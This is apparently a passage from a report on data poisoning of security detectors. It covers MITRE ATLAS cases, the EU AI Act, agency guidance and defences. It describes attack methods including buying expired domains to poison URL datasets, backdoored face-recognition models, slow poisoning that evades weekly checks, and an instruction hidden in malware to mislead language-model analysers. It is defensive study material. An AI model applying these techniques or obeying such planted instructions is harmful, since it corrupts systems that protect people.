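The other poisoning incident involved Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours. Users sent it abusive messages until it produced similar language. Some of them used a command that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, which is not evidence of learning. However, according to MITRE, Tay also used such language unprompted with other people.

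The poisoning exercise involved large public datasets that are lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so researchers could buy them and control what later users of the datasets would download. The researchers only counted the download requests and did not poison any models.

If the count also included tampering with a finished model's predictions, it would gain several exercises but no incidents. In one exercise, Microsoft researchers identified 54 Android apps, including some for face authentication, whose models an attacker could modify. The victim would still have to install the altered app.

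These are the seven incidents that involve detectors:

| Incident | Target | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal Poisoning | Malware classifiers | Somebody uploaded many mutants of one ransomware program |
| Camera hijack | A Shanghai tax office's face check | Two people turned photographs into videos and showed these to the system |
| Clearview AI | A face-search tool | An outside researcher got into a badly configured code repository |
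| ID.me | An identity check for unemployment benefits | A man wore the same wigs in forged licences and selfies |
| Phishing pages | A commercial phishing detector | Attackers altered company logos |
| ProKYC | Identity checks at financial services | Criminals sold a tool for making fake documents and videos |
| Skynet | Language models that examine malware | A malware author hid an instruction in the program |

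Most of these cases are evasion or attempted evasion. Skynet's hidden instruction did not work on any model that the security company Check Point tested. The Clearview case comes closest to poisoning. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the model misidentify people, but there is no report that anyone did.

Evasion was also profitable. The pair in Shanghai collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices, and the man who used wigs received at least $3.4 million.

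These counts can't show how common poisoning is, because ATLAS is not a representative sample. It leaves out the 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus automation and the attempts to mislead Gmail's filter. Its focus has also changed. Ten of the first 22 case studies concern detectors, compared with four of the 46 that MITRE has added since March 2025. Most of the newer ones are about language models and the software built around them.

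The AI Incident Database, another public collection, overlaps with ATLAS, so adding their totals would count some cases twice. MITRE links four of its ATLAS case studies to entries in that database, and Tay is the only poisoning case among the four. The links don't show what else the database contains.

### The registries that Trend Micro found

The security company Trend Micro submitted a case to ATLAS that it describes as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" against an AI model in the cloud. But MITRE lists the case (AML.CS0028) as an exercise and names Trend Micro's researchers as the actor.

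The researchers found more than 8,000 private registries that anyone on the internet could reach. These registries store container images, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. About 70 per cent of the registries allowed outsiders to add or replace images. The researchers downloaded over 20,000 images, which contained 1,453 different AI models, including some for recognising faces and identity documents.

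After that, MITRE's account describes only how an attacker could alter a model, upload it under its original name and wait for the owner's software to install it automatically. Neither account names a victim or reports a wrong decision by an altered model. Trend Micro writes elsewhere on the same page that a compromise "could" poison a model's development. The company may have chosen not to describe a real attack, but the published evidence shows only that one was possible.

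The case also isn't data poisoning, because the attacker would replace a finished model without touching its training data. It is still relevant to biometrics, since an attacker could easily use a writable registry to deliver a face-recognition model with a backdoor. The figures don't show how many of the writable registries held face-recognition models.

### Worry and experience

Companies have said they worry about poisoning, but this doesn't show that they have found it. In a 2020 Microsoft study, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that most participants in that study did not know how to respond to such attacks and that poisoning was their main concern.

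Later studies found that practitioners felt little urgency about defending their models. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, many developers told Boenisch and colleagues in 2021 that they had never thought about securing their models. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers and found that a third felt insecure about attacks on machine learning, and most didn't understand the subject well enough to protect a system in use. Also in 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked a larger group of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

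Cinà (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, writes that companies fear poisoning more than any other attack because it can do great harm and is hard to detect. His thesis is a technical study of poisoning, not a survey of companies. Trend Micro, which sells security products, also says that organisations fear poisoned training data, but it cites no survey.

None of these results shows how many companies had confirmed an attack. Even if Kumar and colleagues had asked all 28 companies and every one had said no, that would be weak evidence that poisoning is rare. If 10 per cent of all companies had found poisoning, a random sample of 28 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. A company that has never checked its training data could also say no without knowing whether the data had been poisoned.

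Forecasts are not a reliable guide to how often poisoning happens. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion). That would have made such attacks routine, but the ATLAS catalogue lists only seven incidents of any kind from before 2023. The catalogue is incomplete, but it is unlikely to have missed so many attacks.

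### Why attackers may not bother

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and Norton, argue that real attackers use simple methods because these need few resources and work well enough. The phishing incident in ATLAS, which involved cropped and blurred logos, comes from their paper. The changes fooled the model that compared logos, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.

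The researchers conclude from cases like this one that a model is usually only one part of a security system, and that outsiders often can't see the model or observe its output directly. They may not know whether the system reacted to them, or why. This is a bigger problem for poisoning than for evasion. An attacker who disguises a file can at least see whether the malware runs on the victim's computer, but one who uploads a file to poison a classifier may wait weeks for the next version and still not know whether the file entered the training set.

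Academic research often studies conditions unlike those in deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89 per cent tested only neural networks, 63 per cent focused on computer vision and 80 per cent ran experiments on standard benchmarks. Malware classifiers and fraud screens often use decision trees rather than neural networks. In many poisoning experiments, the attacker also has knowledge that would be hard to get, such as an exact copy of a bank's model or a water plant's retraining schedule.

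Researchers reasonably test against the worst case because they want to know whether a system is safe against a capable attacker, and the secrets that protect it now may leak later. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out such attackers in the future. But these experiments measure how much damage an attack could do, and their success rates don't measure how often anyone attempts one.

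Sceptics also point to the cost of an attack. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not calculating an adversarial example. He asked why a company should give priority to this threat when so many more common attacks already got past detection. Such tools may have become cheaper to build since then. MITRE lists LAMEHUG, malware reported in 2025 that used a language model to write its commands, so some attackers already automate part of their work.

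Berlin's remark and the paper's main case studies are about evasion. The argument also applies well to elaborate poisoning, such as choosing a backdoor pattern from a classifier's importance scores, but less well to crude poisoning, which can take less effort than evasion. Pressing "not spam" in a few hundred mailboxes, for example, requires no knowledge of the filter. The poisoning that companies have reported or alleged in the field is mostly crude, as one would expect from Apruzzese and colleagues' reasoning.

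### Rare or undetected?

Another possible reason for the small number of public cases is that victims don't notice poisoning or don't talk about it. If there are $N$ attacks, the expected number of public cases is

$$N \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{confirmed}} \times p_{\text{published}}$$

where $p_{\text{noticed}}$ is the share of attacks whose effects the victim notices, $p_{\text{confirmed}}$ is the share of those that the victim recognises as deliberate, and $p_{\text{published}}$ is the share of those that become public. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, victims notice 10 per cent, recognise half of these as deliberate and publish 4 per cent of the confirmed ones. The public would hear of two cases. It would also hear of two if there were only four attacks and victims recognised all of them but published half.

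Probably few poisoning attacks are noticed, few of those are identified as poisoning, and few of those are made public. A targeted attack rarely shows up in overall accuracy, and when accuracy does fall, engineers may blame concept drift or careless labelling. A company that confirms an attack has little to gain from admitting it, and the details could help the next attacker.

Evasion also leaves more traces that outsiders can find. Check Point could study Skynet because somebody had uploaded the malware to VirusTotal, and Cato Networks found ProKYC because criminals were selling it. When a bank's training data contains poisoned payments, usually only the bank can see them. The ransomware mutants were an exception because they arrived through VirusTotal. Public catalogues would therefore list more cases of evasion than poisoning even if the two were equally common.

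However, this explains only why the record could be incomplete. It is not evidence that hidden attacks exist, and it is less convincing for availability attacks, which users would soon notice.

To find out which explanation is right, companies would need to keep the training data for each version of a detector, together with a record of where every example and label came from. They could then compare the likely causes of a new error:

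| Check | Concept drift | Honest labelling mistakes | Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain without the suspect examples | The error usually remains | The error shrinks | The error shrinks |
| Trace the suspect examples | Many unconnected sources | Often one analyst, supplier or labelling rule | Often a few linked senders or accounts |
| Look at what happened next | No particular group benefits | No particular group benefits | Somebody connected to the examples exploits the error |

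Retraining changes some decisions no matter which examples the engineers remove, so they should also retrain without an equal number of randomly chosen examples and compare the results. Tracing can fail if the attacker uses a botnet or hacked accounts. The last check probably gives the best evidence of intent, but it won't help if the attacker never exploited the error or if the company didn't keep records of later inputs.

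A company can also measure how well it finds poison. It could add known poisoned examples to a copy of its training data, without telling the team that searches for them, and train a test model on the result. If the team finds 80 per cent of these simulated attacks, a year without discoveries is reassuring, because two real attacks would both escape only 4 per cent of the time. If it finds 10 per cent, a year without discoveries provides almost no reassurance, because the team could miss 28 real attacks in a row about 5 per cent of the time. These figures assume that real attacks are as hard to find as simulated ones and that the team's chances of finding each attack are independent.

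To estimate how common poisoning is across an industry, companies would have to report how many models they checked, how they checked them and how often they found nothing. If they had to disclose only confirmed attacks, a company that never checked would look the same as one that checked and found nothing.

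## Official guidance, common controls and the law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, explicitly requires companies to deal with data poisoning, but only in AI systems that it classifies as high-risk (Article 15(5)). Most malware scanners, spam filters, payment-fraud screens and face locks fall outside that class.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must address data poisoning and evasion where appropriate, with measures that suit the risks and circumstances. It isn't obvious how this applies to someone who uses a feedback channel in the normal way. For example, a spammer has permission to press "not spam" in their own mailbox, but not to use the button to deceive the filter.

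### Which detectors the AI Act covers

The Act defines most high-risk uses in a list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. The list has these consequences for detectors:

| Detector | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware scanner, spam filter or assistant that reads security alerts | Generally no | The list doesn't include them |
| Face lock on a phone or account | No | Point 1(a) excludes biometric verification |
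| Face search that identifies people at a distance | Yes | Point 1(a) includes remote identification |
| Payment-fraud screen | Generally no | Point 5(b) covers credit scoring and excepts the detection of financial fraud |
| Anomaly detector in a water plant | Depends on its purpose | Point 2 covers safety components |

The exclusion for face locks applies only if the system's sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions unlocking a device, using a service and entering premises (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recital 54 also excludes biometric systems used only for cybersecurity or the protection of personal data. The legislators excluded verification because it probably has a minor impact on people's rights compared with remote identification, which can process many people's faces without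 their active involvement (recital 17).

That reason concerns surveillance more than security. A backdoor in a face-recognition network could put many accounts at risk even if every customer used the network only for verification.

For infrastructure, recital 55 excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, also narrows the term "safety component" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A detector sold only to find intruders in a water plant's network would therefore probably not count as a safety component, while one meant to stop a tank from overflowing could, even though an attacker might poison both in the same way.

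A payment-fraud screen doesn't judge whether somebody can repay a loan, so point 5(b) probably wouldn't cover it even without the exception. The exception matters more to lenders. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it covers tools that look for forged identity documents or suspicious patterns in credit applications. A lender may use such a tool's output in a credit assessment without making the tool high-risk. Poisoning the tool could then affect who gets a loan, even though Article 15(5) wouldn't apply to it.

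The draft is less clear about a system that both detects fraud and scores credit. In one paragraph, the European Commission says the exception depends on whether fraud detection is the main purpose. Elsewhere, in a discussion of banks' capital requirements, it says the main purpose is irrelevant if credit scoring is one of the purposes. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the fraud exception, but they are high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. Life and health insurance has no fraud exception, so a fraud check built into a pricing system is high-risk unless it counts as a separate system.

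Recital 58 also excludes fraud detection in financial services but doesn't explain why. The European Commission's general reason for keeping the list short is to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems. The legislators classified systems by the harm their decisions could do to people, and a detector can be harmless by that measure and still be an attractive target.

Providers of the detectors that the Act covers also have more time to comply. National Law Review reports that the duties for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The European Union says it delayed the dates because technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

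### Rules for banks

Financial companies have other duties whether or not their fraud screens are high-risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and payment companies since January 2025. It requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of their data, keep backups, test their systems, manage risks from technology suppliers and report major incidents. It has no specific rule on training data, but its general duties cover the records a bank uses to train its models.

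These duties help against an employee or intruder who changes labels in a database. They would do little against the attacker in the Milan experiment, because every missed fraud is an authentic record of a payment the bank made, and protecting that record would not correct its wrong label.

Guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models, deals more directly with this. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to assess the quality and relevance of the data behind their models, have people independent of the developers validate each model, and compare its predictions with later outcomes. The guidance doesn't mention poisoning, but the comparison could expose it once victims complain, although a missed fraud that nobody reports would still count as a correct prediction.

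### Advice from the security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on securing the data used in AI systems. The advice is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

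NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) treats poisoning partly as a problem of suppliers and storage. It recommends that companies use trusted sources, sign each revision of the data and stop a training run if the database fails its integrity check. It also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised material.

Hashes are useful for public datasets that consist of web addresses. An attacker can often buy enough expired addresses to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the dataset's publisher stored a hash of every original file, the buyer's replacements would fail the check. But a hash can't show whether the original file was harmless, and it doesn't help with a live feed, where every file is new.

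The NSA and its partners say that companies need to verify and validate a model each time it takes in new data or user feedback during operation. This is demanding for a detector that retrains every day, and more so for a face lock that may update after any successful unlock. The NSA and its partners also recommend filtering the data before every training run and combining different models, so that poisoned data that misleads one may not mislead the others.

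Some of the advice fits security detectors poorly. The agencies suggest that slow changes in performance probably mean drift, while abrupt ones more likely mean an attack. The Boiling Frog attack, the false readings in the water plant and the coloured glasses all worked in small steps, so a company that followed this rule could mistake attacks that adapt to retraining for drift. The agencies also recommend trusting web material that appears on many sites. Antivirus companies relied on similar agreement before 2013, and it failed because they copied each other.

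Another suggestion is to add more clean data until it outnumbers the poison. This helps protect some models, but it gave language models little protection in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe precise filtering methods for large collections of web data and call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

### Defences with guarantees and without them

AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025), reviews the research in more detail and is also voluntary guidance. Some of the defences have mathematical guarantees. One is deep partition aggregation, in which a company divides its training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote.

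Suppose 101 models judge a file, and 80 vote "malware" while 21 vote "harmless". An attacker has to change at least 30 votes to reverse the result, which takes at least 30 poisoned examples because each example is used to train only one model. This guarantee is modest, since the malware backdoors by Severi and colleagues typically used thousands of files. Each model also learns from only about 1 per cent of the data, which may include hardly any examples of a new attack.

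Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any one example can influence a model. NIST gave it as an example of a defence against targeted poisoning that may reduce accuracy. A detector trained this way could have trouble with rare attacks, because the limit applies to the few genuine examples of them as well as to poisoned ones.

Most defences have no such guarantee. Filters that remove unusual examples work better when the attacker supplies a large share of the data than when only a few examples are poisoned. Researchers developed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and triggers that always look the same. NIST also cites a finding that a defender can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. For instance, an odd pattern in thousands of harmless programs could be a trigger or something a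 popular compiler adds.

Defences are also hard to compare. NIST points to a lack of reliable benchmarks, so researchers test under different assumptions. New defences often look strong until somebody designs an attack against them. A company therefore can't choose a defence on its published detection rate alone, and would do better to test a few on its own data against attackers who know how the defences work.

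### Recording origins and limiting sources

Several controls don't depend on recognising a poisoned example. A company can record who sent each example, when it arrived, who or what supplied the label and who changed it later. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed record that people can add to but can't secretly delete from. Such a record makes it harder for an intruder to insert or relabel examples unnoticed.

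The record of where training examples came from can also show that five vendors' verdicts all go back to one scanner. It doesn't establish that a sender is honest, and it may trace an example only to a hacked account or a file-sharing platform. Keeping the record hardly delays retraining, but refusing examples of unknown origin does, because much new malware first appears in anonymous uploads.

Capping the data accepted from each source limits the damage from a malicious sender who gets past other checks. Suppose a company retrains its malware classifier on 200,000 new files and accepts at most 200 (0.1 per cent) from any one source. An attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned files must control five sources that appear independent. That would stop a careless attacker but not one with a botnet. With spam filters that weight reports by each user's past accuracy, the attacker must also build or steal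 a good reputation.

The cap limits what the classifier can learn when an honest source is the first to see an attack. If one customer submits 5,000 variants of a new malware family, the classifier learns from only 200 of them until other customers are hit. An analyst could lift the cap after checking a sample, which takes much less time than checking all 5,000.

A face lock gets every picture through the same camera, so it can't limit how much each sender contributes. It can instead give the pictures taken at enrolment a fixed minimum weight, however many later samples it accepts. An owner whose face changes a lot would then have to enrol again sooner.

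### Testing a new model before release

A test set outside the feedback loop contains examples that people have checked, and neither user reports nor automatic verdicts can add to it. It catches poisoning that causes many errors, even if the live data contains the same wrong labels as the training data. It can easily miss a narrow attack. If an attack blocks one legitimate message in 50,000, a test set of 10,000 messages has only about an 18 per cent chance of containing an affected message, and a single error would be easy to overlook.

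The test set also goes out of date. A new model that correctly adapts to changed behaviour may do worse on last year's examples, and a strict pass mark would then keep the older, less useful model in service. Adding recent examples solves this, but somebody has to check them first, which may take months for payments.

Engineers can run the new model silently beside the old one, as Bursztein suggested for spam filters, to test it on current data without waiting for labels. If disagreements suddenly rise, they can examine the inputs on which the models differ. However, the trial won't expose a backdoor if no input containing its trigger arrives during that time.

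Comparing each version only with the previous one also misses slow drift. If a company allows each weekly version to change up to 1 per cent of decisions, an attacker who changes 0.5 per cent every week will pass every check, yet after 20 weeks up to 10 per cent of decisions may differ from the original model's. Also comparing each new version with a much older one would reveal this, though engineers would have to separate the attacker's changes from the useful ones made since then.

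A one-week trial delays protection against new attacks by a week. During that week, companies can use signatures or hand-written rules against threats they have already confirmed. This works for a known malicious file or a stolen account, but less well for attacks that only a retrained model would recognise.

### Removing data and going back

When poisoning gets through, a company can limit the harm by returning to an earlier version of the model, which is fast if it has kept that version and the software that goes with it. But if the poison entered ten weeks ago, last week's version is poisoned too, and a clean version won't have been trained on the new attacks of the past ten weeks.

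Deleting the bad examples and retraining keeps the rest of what the detector has learned. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a known wrong decision back to the training examples that caused it. Somebody has to notice the wrong decision first, and a company that has deleted its old training data may be unable to trace the cause. Privacy rules can make it hard to decide how much payment and face data to keep, because keeping every record for a future investigation leaves more personal data to protect.

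Some of the poisoned data may be outside the model, such as missed frauds in customers' payment histories or a false summary in an assistant's memory. Engineers have to correct these records too. Restoring them all from an old backup would erase legitimate changes along with the false ones.
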